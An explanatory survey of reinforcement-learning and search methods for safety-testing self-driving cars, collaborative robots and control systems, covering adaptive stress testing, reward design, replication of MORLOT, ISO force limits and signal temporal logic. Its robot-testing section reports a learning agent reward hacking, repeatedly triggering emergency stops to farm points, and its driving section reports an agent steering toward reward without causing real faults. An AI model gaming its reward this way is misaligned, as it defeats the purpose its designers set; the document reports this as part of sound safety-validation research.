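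Koren and colleagues then used the algorithm to transfer a failure from one simulator to another. A detailed driving simulator, which may generate camera images and run all of the car's software, is too slow for a long search. So they first found a collision in a crude simulator and used that run as the starting run in the detailed one. The same disturbances may not cause a collision in the detailed simulator, but similar ones often do. Training started ten steps before the end of the run, and the starting point moved back four steps after each success. If the starting point moved back five times in a row without a collision, the algorithm rejected the original failure as a product of the crude simulator.

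| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps: direct search | Detailed steps: backward algorithm, new network | Detailed steps: backward algorithm, network from the crude simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the time step | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Precision of positions and speeds | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Smoothing of sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
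| Laser-based perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

In the second and third rows, the total number of steps goes up, so the method saves time only if crude steps are fast enough. In the third row, 112,000 crude steps save at most 42,050 detailed ones, so a crude step must take less than three-eighths as long as a detailed one. This condition is easily met when the detailed simulator is an industrial one. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about four and a half days. The car still used the simple driving formula, so this tested the method, not a real self-driving system.

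Reusing the network from the crude simulator was fastest in the published cases. In other cases it found no failures while a new network did, possibly because the reused network's disturbances no longer varied enough. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator. For example, a crude simulator without a camera can't produce a collision caused by glare.

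### Collisions no driver could avoid

Many of these collisions reveal nothing about the car. In the first and third scenarios of the original study, the pedestrian turns and walks into the car. Only the second scenario pointed to a flaw: the car doesn't watch people approaching the kerb. Koren and colleagues blamed their definition of failure, which included every collision, and suggested counting only those for which the car is responsible.

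Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, did this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that determine who is to blame for an accident. The rules define a minimum safe distance. For a car approaching something stationary at speed *v*, it is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*),

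where *ρ* is the response time, *a* the highest acceleration allowed during that time and *b* the braking required afterwards. With the values that Corso and colleagues chose, including a response time of zero, the safe distance at 25 miles per hour is 9.1 metres. A response time of half a second would raise it to 15.6 metres. They warn that such choices affect which failures the search finds.

The car behaves improperly in any time step in which it is too close to someone and doesn't respond as the rules require. Under the new reward, a collision is a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. This share also replaces miss distance as the heuristic, on the assumption that runs with more improper steps are closer to a collision. (The printed formula subtracts the share, which would push the agent the wrong way.)

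Corso and colleagues trained one network with each reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it. The improvement is partly due to the test's design, because the same rules define both the reward and the measure of success.

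Another experiment added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To compare two paths, the program divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. The experiment had two cars and two pedestrians, and a gap of less than half a metre counted as a failure.

| Cause of the failure | Original reward | With the bonus for difference |
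|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The first car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The search ran for the same number of iterations, but ten of the 25 failures now pointed to a possible flaw in the driving, compared with none before. This is better evidence than the RSS result, because the bonus contains no information about blame. But the pedestrian still caused most of the failures, and Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes for future work.

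A later approach uses human judgement instead of formal rules. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2021), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, trained a classifier on traffic situations that people had labelled dangerous or safe, and rewarded the agent for situations the classifier rated as dangerous. When the classifier was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of two starting situations on a simulated three-lane motorway, the median share of steps that were improper under RSS was 32% with this reward, compared with 21% with a reward based on distance alone. This reward did not use RSS, so RSS is a fairer measure here.

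However, this reward has no likelihood term, so the search is no longer directed at the most likely failure. The agent controls the eight nearest cars, each with five manoeuvres, giving 390,625 combinations per step. Du and Driggs-Campbell argue that assigning realistic probabilities to these combinations may be infeasible because drivers react to each other.

### Does learning beat random search?

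The crossing studies compared search methods with each other but not with random testing. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) compared learning with random testing and reported that learning was better. They tested the 2021 version of TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car from camera and laser data, in the detailed driving simulator CARLA. That version led CARLA's public ranking at the time.

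The testing method MORLOT looks for violations of six requirements: the car must keep to its lane, avoid hitting the vehicle in front, a pedestrian or a fixed object, arrive on time, and obey traffic rules. At each step, it makes one of 17 small changes to the vehicle in front, the pedestrian or the weather. In four-hour sessions on three routes, MORLOT found violations of more requirements than random testing or established search methods did.

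Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with random testing in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using twice as many sessions. They reproduced the original numbers, but found that the two methods had counted collisions differently. In MORLOT's sessions, a collision counted whenever the simulator's sensors detected one. In the random sessions, an initially undocumented setting made the program rely on the distance between objects instead. That distance often stayed slightly above zero when objects collided, so the program missed those collisions.

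| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, collisions counted by sensor | Random testing, original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The table gives the average number of violations per session. On the left turn, the car hit the vehicle in front 9.2 times per session under random testing, but the original setting recorded none of these collisions. Once both methods used the sensors, Giamattei and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how many requirements the car violated or how quickly.

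They then examined why MORLOT had learned so little. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each state and an estimated return for each action. MORLOT's state is a string of 19 unrounded numbers, such as positions, speeds and the amount of fog, so gaps of 10.01 and 10.02 metres get separate rows. The table gained nearly one row per step, which means the agent almost never returned to a state and could hardly use anything it had learned.

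The reward caused another problem. MORLOT targets whichever unviolated requirement gave the highest reward at the previous step, and for most requirements the reward is one divided by the distance to a violation. The car often passed close to fixed objects such as signs, which produced high rewards, but it never hit one. After violating the easier requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its time trying to make the car hit a fixed object.

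Giamattei and colleagues next tested a single requirement, that the car not hit the vehicle in front. Q-learning still did no better than random testing, so the competing requirements can't have been the only problem. A deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network and so treats similar states similarly, caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn.

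The state encoding is therefore the most likely main cause, although the experiment doesn't isolate it, since the DQN also trains differently, for instance by reusing stored experience. Q-learning with rounded states would have been a more direct test.

The left turn shows a remaining fault in the reward. The DQN agent received a small reward at every step for being close to the test car, and a reward of one million for a collision. It learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the test car, which reduced the distance but rarely led to a collision. In random testing, the steering commands mostly cancelled out, so the front vehicle drove almost straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped partly in the lane, where TransFuser ran into it.

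The DQN's successes on the other two routes were mostly similar. It learned to drive the front vehicle into obstacles on the right so that the vehicle's rear stuck out into the lane. Doubling the number of collisions therefore doesn't mean that it found proportionally more faults.

Learning helped most where random testing rarely succeeded. In the first experiment, random testing caused 1.5 collisions with the vehicle in front per session on the straight route and 0.45 on the right turn, and the DQN later did better than random testing on both routes. It did worse on the left turn, where random testing had caused 9.2 collisions per session. Three routes are a small sample, but the aircraft results fit the same pattern, since random testing found no near collisions and tree search found many. When failures are common, a learner spends part of its limited time exploring while random testing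 is already finding them.

### Validity checks and realism in 2026

Recent work focuses more on which collisions should count. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two neural-network controllers on a simulated two-lane motorway with one other car, driven by the testing agent. A collision is valid only if the agent's car kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked, and didn't accelerate into the car under test from behind. The program checks these conditions with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

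Dynasto searches in two steps. First, a DQN agent learns to cause valid collisions, receiving a bonus of 30 for each one and a penalty for most invalid ones. Then a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, varies the cars' starting positions, lanes, directions and speeds. In this second step, the other car replays actions that caused a collision in the first, while the controller under test chooses its actions anew.

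With 4,000 test runs per method, Dynasto found 60–70% more valid failures than the DQN agent alone. The choice of reward also mattered. An earlier DQN method that rewarded every collision equally found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed the other car's actions in advance, but the DQN agent with the validity rules in its reward found more.

Random search was still useful for choosing the starting conditions. When Humeniuk and colleagues used it in place of the genetic algorithm in the second step, they found fewer failures, but the number of distinct failure patterns did not differ significantly. Dynasto's roughly 200 unique failures per controller fell into about 12 such patterns, including failing to brake for a slowing car and changing lanes into a neighbouring car.

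The label "valid" is generous, though, because two cars travelling at the same speed need a gap of only 5 metres plus the distance covered in 0.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), the gap is 10 metres, which the following car covers in 0.4 seconds. An automatic system that reacts in 0.2 seconds could avoid such a collision, but most human drivers could not.

Other researchers add realism to the reward instead of sorting collisions into valid and invalid. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) simulates traffic on street maps of four accident-prone areas in Hong Kong. A tree search controls one vehicle's steering and acceleration, and the others respond according to a standard traffic model. The reward combines a term for collisions with penalties for abrupt or unnatural driving. At first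 the search adds the uncertainty to each action's estimated value, as usual, which favours actions it has rarely tried. Deeper in the tree, or after enough visits, it subtracts the uncertainty instead, to favour actions that have proved reliable.

The search caused a collision in 85% of 2,000 runs, compared with 75.6% without the realism penalties, so the penalties didn't make collisions harder to find. But Li and colleagues used ordinary driving as the baseline, which caused no collisions, and didn't compare the search with random actions. They also tested no self-driving system, so the results show that the search can steer one vehicle into collisions with simulated traffic, but not that it finds faults in a controller.

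Industry engineers have similar doubts about realism. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at a long-established car maker assessed summaries of 17 studies, including MORLOT. They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and wanted more constraints to keep them plausible. They were more positive about a method that trains several surrounding vehicles to create risky situations together, because it tests how traffic and the self-driving car respond to each other.

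They also thought highly of CCTest, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. It uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situation a car could still handle, then tests whether the car handles it. This rules out unavoidable collisions from the start, at least for situations simple enough to calculate, such as merging or approaching a traffic light.

The assessment covers one company, and the practitioners judged the methods from presentations without trying them. They asked for a common framework for comparing methods. A more basic obstacle, they said, is that many of the company's test scenarios are recordings of real drives that engineers can't freely modify. A testing agent needs a simulator in which its actions change what happens next, which a recording can't provide.

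## Industrial robots and simulated workers who look for hazards

Unlike the pedestrians in the crossing tests, who could only walk, a factory worker can also lean over a table or reach around a fence. Whether that causes an injury depends on where the fence stands, how far an arm extends and how quickly the robot stops. These details matter more as robots leave closed cages and work next to people, who are protected by laser scanners, pressure mats and speed limits. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) modified adaptive stress testing for such workplaces. They put a simulated worker in a robot cell and rewarded it for getting into danger.

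### The simulator as the transition function

Their formulation has five parts, ⟨*S*, *U*, *A*, *φ*, *s*₀⟩:

- *S* is the set of simulator states, which cover the worker, the robot and the workplace.
- *U* is the set of unsafe states, a subset of *S*.
- *A* is the set of actions the worker can perform.
- *φ* is the transition function, with *s*ₖ₊₁ = *φ*(*s*ₖ, *a*).
- *s*₀ is the state in which every run starts.

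*φ* is defined only implicitly, by the robot simulator CoppeliaSim. To find the state that follows when the worker steps forward and leans left, the program runs the simulator for a fifth of a second and reads the new state. *U* is also implicit, because a tester can check whether a given state breaks the safety rule but can't list in advance the states that do.

The transition function *φ* returns a single next state, without probabilities. Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same movements, and they leave random faults, such as a broken sensor, to established methods like fault tree analysis. They also drop the likelihood term from the reward because they want to find hazards however improbable. The search is therefore falsification. This is reasonable for a factory, where ISO 12100 tells designers to consider foreseeable misuse and any probability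 model of workers reaching behind fences would be mostly guesswork.

*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) illustrates the idea with a worker on a grid, three cells away from a robot. The robot starts to brake when the worker enters a monitored cell, and it stops after the worker has taken two more steps. If the worker walks straight ahead, the path crosses two monitored cells and the robot has stopped by the time the worker reaches it. A seven-step detour crosses only one monitored cell, so the worker reaches the robot before it has stopped.

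Huck describes the state of this grid world by the worker's two coordinates and whether the robot is "working" or "stopped". Strictly, an MDP's state must also include how long the robot has been braking, because that affects what happens next. The robot counts as "working" whether it started to brake one step ago or only now, but it will stand still after the next step only in the first case. The state therefore needs a countdown, like the counter in the braking car's state. A full robot simulator already keeps track of the braking.

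### Thirty-six movements and no arms

The next version, in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), gave the worker six walking options (stop, go forward, or turn 45 or 90 degrees to either side) and six postures (upright or bent in one of five directions). These combine into 36 actions, and a run has eight actions, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible runs. Each search was limited to 320 of these, about one in nine billion.

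Each action lasts 200 milliseconds, and a whole run lasts 1.6 seconds. The worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, a speed taken from a safety standard, and so gets at most 2.6 metres from the start. The tester's choice of starting position therefore limits which hazards the search can find.

None of the 36 actions moves an arm. Adding arm movements, with only five positions for each of the arm model's four joints, would raise the number of actions to 22,500. Instead, the program checks at every time step whether the arm can reach the robot. If the robot is close enough, the program samples joint angles within human limits and looks for a pose in which the arm touches the robot without passing through a fence or other obstacle. A sphere around the wrist represents all the positions of the hand.

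In effect, the worker's arm is always in the most dangerous position possible. This lets the search find collisions that involve reaching around a barrier, without needing extra actions. But the check shows only that a dangerous pose exists, not that the worker could get an arm there in time, so it can raise false alarms.

### How much force counts as unsafe

The 2020 version counted any contact with a moving robot as unsafe. That rule is too strict for collaborative robots, some of which are allowed to touch people gently. The 2021 version uses the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that sets a maximum collision force for each region of the body. A state is unsafe if the worker and robot touch and the estimated force exceeds the limit for the body region touched.

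The specification treats the body part as a spring. Setting the energy of the collision equal to the energy of the compressed spring gives

*F* = *v*√(*kμ*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H,

where *v* is the relative speed, *k* the stiffness of the body part, *m*_H its effective mass and *m*_R that of the robot, which is half its moving mass plus its load. Take a body part with an effective mass of 4 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms. Then *μ* is 3 kilograms, and a collision at half a metre per second produces about 237 newtons. If the body part is trapped against a table, it can't recoil, *μ* rises to the robot's full 12 kilograms, and the force doubles.

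Huck and colleagues use the robot's speed without its direction, so a touch counts as unsafe even if the robot is moving away. They leave the final decision to a person, who replays the run and judges whether the hazard is realistic. (The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, took over requirements for collaborative use that were formerly in ISO/TS 15066, as The Robot Report notes.)

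The reward has two parts. A run that reaches an unsafe state earns a bonus of zero or more. A safe run ends with a penalty of one divided by a danger score. For a contact, that score is the force divided by the force limit, so a touch at 80% of the limit brings a penalty of 1.25. Ending the run more than 1.5 metres from the robot brings a penalty of 100. Because the reward has no likelihood term to offset the bonus, every failing run scores higher than every safe one.

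As in the crossing tests, however, the formula uses only the last state, so a near miss earlier in the run doesn't reduce the penalty.

### Six cells with planted faults

To test the method, Huck and colleagues had six robot cells built in simulation, each with one deliberate fault. The cells' designers did not help develop the method, which reduces the risk that the hazards were too easy to find. In each cell, the researchers ran ten tree searches of the kind used on ACAS X, with movements in place of seeds, and ten random searches with the same movements and arm check.

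Tree search missed the hazard once in 60 searches and random search seven times. All the misses came from three cells:

| Cell | Fault | Tree search: average length | Tree search: misses | Random search: average length | Random search: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor mat | The mat covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 131.6 runs | 1 | 203.4 runs | 4 |
| Low speed limit | Contact is harmless for arms and body, but not for the head | 83.1 runs | 0 | 115.8 runs | 1 |
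| Two robots | Each laser scanner stops only the robot on its own side | 69.4 runs | 0 | 174.3 runs | 2 |

In the other three cells, both methods always succeeded. Tree search took 15 to 25 runs on average and random search took 29 to 71. Huck and colleagues call the difference significant in every cell, but search lengths varied so much that it exceeds twice its standard error in only two of the six. Tree search was faster in all six cells, which is stronger evidence of an advantage than the individual differences.

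The search's one miss was in the cell with the sensor mat. A worker there can walk around the mat and reach behind the fence from the side, but the force of the resulting collision depends on where it happens. The search found a collision just below the force limit, which scored far better than staying away, so it kept returning to the same place and never reached the more violent collision nearby. This is called getting stuck in a local optimum. Random search can't get stuck this way, but it still missed the hazard in this cell four times.

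### Collecting risk without colliding

The 2023 study by Huck and colleagues tested the real control software of a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the workers, and the controller predicts where a worker will walk and steers the robot around them. As a backup, a laser scanner triggers an emergency stop when anything comes too close. The testing agent chose the worker's turning rate and walking speed, up to 1.5 metres per second. A collision didn't count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

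A neural network learned to choose these movements under two different rewards, both based on a risk score computed at every time step. A collision scores between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds. If there is no contact but the robot is moving, the score is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance in metres. Otherwise it is zero. The *accumulated* reward equals the score at every step. The *maximum* reward is zero until the end of the run, when it equals the highest score that occurred.

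With the accumulated reward, the agent often engaged in reward hacking, which its designers had not intended. It walked in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, stepped out of the scanner's range so that the robot started again, and repeated this until the run timed out after 30 seconds.

An agent can earn more points by keeping the worker near the robot than by causing a slow collision. Suppose the program scores the risk 20 times a second, and the worker spends 20 seconds of the run 1.3 metres from the moving robot. Each of the 400 scores is about 0.27, for a total of about 109 points. A slow collision earns little more than 100 and ends the run, so the agent can't earn any more. Near misses are also much easier to find than collisions, so the agent encounters them first.

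In some cases this behaviour stalled the simulations completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner zone too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Under the maximum reward, repeating a near miss earns no extra reward, and they found no reward hacking. Average computing time also fell, by between 19% and 61% depending on the setting. It fell even in the settings without a laser scanner, where the agent couldn't trigger scanner stops, so it had probably been loitering near the robot there too.

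The reward of the 2020 study had the same fault. It gave e^*v*/(*d*² + 1) points after each action, where *v* is the robot's speed, and no bonus for a collision. A worker who stays half a metre from a robot moving at one metre per second for all eight actions gets about 14.8 points after the final penalty, while one who is hit on the third action gets at most 8.2. The search still worked well, probably because one collision was enough and a worker who stays that close will eventually hit the robot by accident. Its two variants found the hazard in 28 and 29 of 30 searches, compared with 14 for random search.

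As printed, the 2023 formula still leaves room for reward hacking. It gives 100 points for any contact, even when the simulated worker walks into a stationary robot, which Huck and colleagues explicitly don't count as a failure. Unless their program excludes such contacts, the agent could collect half the highest possible reward without revealing any fault.

### A maximum depends on the past

Using the highest risk so far as the reward violates the MDP assumption that reward depends only on the current state and action, because the highest risk depends on the whole run. Two runs can end with the worker and robot in identical positions but earn different rewards because the robot nearly hit the worker ten seconds earlier in one of them. This difference looks like noise to a learner that observes only the positions.

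Adding the highest risk score so far to the state restores the Markov property. The program can then also spread the reward over the run by giving the agent the increase whenever the score sets a new record. Risk scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 would produce rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum score of 0.6 (if the discount factor is 1). The agent would then get feedback during the run but no extra reward for repeating a near miss.

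Huck and colleagues define the state as the simulation's state, which doesn't include such a record. The omission probably did little harm. A collision that counts as a failure ends the run and nearly always sets the highest score, so the past matters mainly for telling safe runs apart.

### More collisions of the same kinds

Huck and colleagues report that learning caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations with the maximum reward and in 19 with the accumulated reward. The random baseline was fair, since they kept its simulated worker from walking into walls. But the 27 configurations combine three starting positions, three scanner settings and three algorithms, so the algorithms can be compared in only nine combinations of position and scanner setting. They ran each of these nine three times, so the 27 may refer to individual test runs.

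They also sorted the collisions into nine kinds by criteria such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. Only eight kinds are possible without a scanner, and all three methods found all eight from every starting position. Counting nine kinds for each of the six settings with a scanner gives a total of 54. Learning found 38 of these with the maximum reward and 37 with the accumulated reward, and random sampling found 35. No method found all nine kinds in any setting.

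The agent produced many more collisions but hardly any new kinds. Huck and colleagues had feared a worse result, in which it settled on one type of collision and missed the rest. They suggest rewarding the agent for failures that differ from earlier ones, as Corso and colleagues did for cars. The number of kinds matters more than the number of collisions to an engineer fixing the robot, and by that measure 20,000 random runs were nearly as useful as 20,000 runs by the learning agent.

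### What experts can see

ISO 12100 requires a hazard analysis as part of a four-step procedure: define the limits of the machine and its use, identify the hazards, estimate the risks, and decide which of them need action. The procedure starts again after each new safety measure, because the measure may itself create a hazard. Huck interviewed 16 experts from the German automation industry and surveyed another 28 online. Most used office software such as spreadsheets, and none used the newer methods from the research literature. A majority wanted simulations of collisions, but fewer than half expected these to replace measurements on real robots.

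HAZOP and STPA make the experts' search more systematic. STPA, for example, has them consider four ways each command can go wrong: it is missing, it comes when it shouldn't, its timing is wrong, or it lasts too long or not long enough. In the cell with the sensor mat, an analyst considering a missing "stop" command would ask how someone could get in without stepping on the mat. But the control diagram doesn't show the width of the mat or the length of an arm, so the analyst still has to work out from other drawings whether a worker can reach the robot.

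The simulated worker finds that out by trying. But an experienced analyst may also think of hazards that the simulator and the 36 movements don't cover, such as a sharp edge on a workpiece, a failed sensor or a colleague who presses the start button.

### What a formal model can see

SAFER-HRC, which Askarpour and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the best-known formal tool for collaborative robots. Its users describe the worker, the robot, the layout and the task in temporal logic. A program called Zot then searches for a sequence of events that fits this description but breaks a safety rule. *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) explains that Zot returns either such a sequence or "unsatisfiable", meaning that none exists in the model within the time span checked. To keep the model small, users divide the workspace into a few large areas. The tool can therefore cover every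 order in which a worker might do things, but it can't tell whether an arm is five centimetres too short to reach the robot. A link to a 3D simulator lets users look at the hazards, but the search still runs on the formal model.

Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, compared a formal model with a simulator on the same two robot cells. Their formal model consists of small automata, which are diagrams of states and permitted events such as "pick up part" or "press start". It has no timing and counts a collision whenever the worker is in the shared workspace while the robot is running.

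Huck and colleagues found the dangerous sequences by adapting a method for designing controllers. The method normally takes a set of desired states and removes all behaviour from which a system can no longer reach them. They marked the collisions as the desired states, so the method kept every behaviour that could still end in a collision. For the first cell, this gave a model with 90 states and 22 dangerous sequences of up to ten events.

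They then replayed these sequences in the simulator, supplying only the worker's actions. This checks the formal model's explicit transition function against the simulator's implicit one. In the formal model, the robot may stop before the worker enters, but in the simulator, whether it stops in time depends on its braking.

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous in both models | 22 | 44 |
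| Dangerous only in the formal model (false alarm) | 0 | 39 |
| Dangerous only in the simulator (missed alarm) | 1 | 11 |

In the second, more complex cell, nearly half of the formal model's 83 alarms were false, mainly because its map of the workspace was coarse. It also missed 11 of the 55 behaviours that the simulator showed to be dangerous. In one of these, the worker is still bent over the workpiece and presses the start button with an elbow, and the robot hits the worker's head. The formal model did not include elbows. It may have missed more than 11 dangerous behaviours, since the count includes only those that a search in the simulator happened to find.

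Even so, the combination found significantly more dangerous sequences in 500 simulation runs than tree search or random sampling alone. The formal step took less than a second, while 500 simulations took about half an hour. Tree search did better than random sampling in the first cell, where dangerous sequences were rare, but worse in the second, where they were common. The driving tests showed the same pattern. Huck and colleagues suggest splitting the computing budget between the combined method and a search in the simulator alone, which isn't limited by what the formal model leaves out.

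### Keeping the worker on the job

A simulated worker who is rewarded only for danger may do things that no real worker would, such as wandering around the cell until the robot hits them. In a 2021 study of a worker with six steps to perform, Huck and colleagues used an automaton to exclude sequences that the workflow makes impossible. They then prioritized the remaining sequences that differed least from the normal workflow, assuming that small mistakes are the most realistic.

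Cronrath, Huck and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Safety Falsification by Automata Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the agent to maximise risk plus *λ* times a reward for relevant behaviour, which an automaton defines. Choosing *λ* is difficult because the simulated worker wanders off if it is too small, and does the job perfectly, so that nothing goes wrong, if it is too large. They use Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that treats relevance as a constraint and adjusts *λ* during training, raising it when the behaviour falls short and lowering it when there is slack. In a robot cell, their method produced tests that were as dangerous as those from random sampling and ordinary Q-learning, but more relevant.

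Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand what is relevant. Bumping the start button with an elbow isn't part of any workflow, so a strict automaton would exclude it. Penalizing such actions is safer in this respect than forbidding them, because a sufficiently dangerous accident can still outweigh the penalty.

Huck and colleagues later developed a simulation-based risk assessment tool with researchers from the robot maker ABB, described in *Development of a Simulation-based Risk Assessment Tool for HRC Applications* (2022). In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues have people and robots look for hazards together, and tried this with robots in a household and a lunar habitat. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) computes a hazard score from the distances between the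 worker's limbs and the robot, the robot's speed and the direction of the worker's head. It compares scenarios that its authors supply, but a testing agent could use such a score as its reward.

*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor that runs alongside the robot, classifies the current risk and selects a response, with computer-checked proofs of the monitor's correctness. Its case study applies the monitor to seven chosen situations, from a robot working alone to an emergency. The proofs concern the monitor's decisions. Whether a real robot then brakes before it reaches the worker depends on sensor delays, stopping distances and the layout of the cell, which Huck's simulated workers were built to test.

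## Control systems whose requirements depend on history

A collision can be detected from a single simulator state, but many requirements concern the order and timing of events. For example, an automatic gearbox may have to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, and a violation can't be detected from the gearbox's state at one moment.

Researchers compare falsification methods on requirements of this kind in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the models, which include an automatic transmission, an engine controller that regulates the mix of air and fuel, a line of five cars following one another, and a pacemaker. In the transmission model, the testing agent can set the throttle and the brake to any values within fixed ranges, and no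 run counts as more likely than another.

### Requirements as formulas

Most of these requirements are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which combines inequalities about signals with statements about time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and a subscript gives the interval in which the statement must hold. The formula □[0,20] (*v* < 120) requires the speed *v* to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Four of the competition's requirements come up again below:

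| Short name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | The speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds |
| First gear | After a shift into first gear, the gearbox stays there for 2.5 seconds |
| Low revs | If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8 |
| Car gap | At any time in the first 65 seconds, a 5-second stretch in which the last two cars are at least 8 apart begins within the next 30 seconds |

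A smaller example can be worked by hand. A car receives a warning whenever it is less than 10 metres from an obstacle, and it must stop within three steps of any warning. "Stopped" means slower than 0.5 metres per second. With *g* for the gap and *v* for the speed, the requirement is

□[0,3] ( *g* < 10 → ◇[0,3] *v* < 0.5 ).

*Robustness* is a number that measures how far a run is from breaking its requirement. It extends the idea of miss distance, because it also measures how badly a failing run fails. A positive value means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative one that it doesn't. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

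- The robustness of *v* < 0.5 is the margin, 0.5 − *v*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of −A and B.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval, and "eventually" the largest.

Suppose each step lasts one second and the car brakes as follows.

| Step | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | No warning: *g* − 10 | Best stopping margin, this step and next three | Larger of the two |
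|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 6 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | | | |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | | | |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | | | |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.5, so the run meets the requirement with a margin of half a metre per second. If the car is still moving at 1 metre per second at step 5 and stops only at step 6, the best stopping margin from step 2 and the robustness of the run both fall to −0.5. The car has then broken the rule, even though it stops safely in front of the obstacle.

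This calculation compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the units. With the gap in kilometres, the robustness of the failing run is −0.002 instead of −0.5. The sign is the same, but the number now reflects the gap and hides the speed. The competition's low-revs requirement has the same problem, because engine speeds run into the thousands and car speeds only into the tens. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids such comparisons by choosing one part of the formula at a time and trying to break that part. (Anyone copying the rules from Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, should note that "and" is printed there with the larger value, which would let a run pass by meeting only one of two conditions.)

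### Why the car's position and speed are not enough

Two cars can have the same position and speed when only one of them is in a failure state. For example, both could be three metres from the obstacle and rolling at 1 metre per second. One approached quickly and got its first warning a step ago, at seven metres, so it has two more steps in which to stop. The other crept up from nine metres and got its first warning three steps ago, so it has already broken the rule.

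The physics is still Markovian, since gap, speed and braking determine what happens next. But the reward depends on the past, as the maximum-risk reward did in the robot tests.

One remedy is to put the recent past into the state. If the gap and speed can each take 100 values, there are 10,000 states, and remembering four successive ones allows up to 10¹⁶ combinations. A timer needs far less memory:

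1. If the car is stopped, switch the timer off.
2. If the car is moving, has a warning and the timer is off, set it to 3.
3. If the car is moving and the timer is already running, subtract 1.
4. If the timer reaches 0, the run has failed.

In the run that meets the requirement, the timer reads off, off, 3, 2, 1, off, off. In the failing run, it reaches 0 at step 5. The timer has five possible values, so adding it to the state increases the number of states from 10,000 to 50,000, and "timer at 0" becomes an ordinary failure state. One timer is enough because the oldest unanswered warning has the earliest deadline, and a stop answers every pending warning.

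A program that tracks a requirement like this is called a *monitor*. It works from the simulator's outputs, so a tester can add one to a black box. But the memory of the system under test stays hidden, so the state may still be incomplete.

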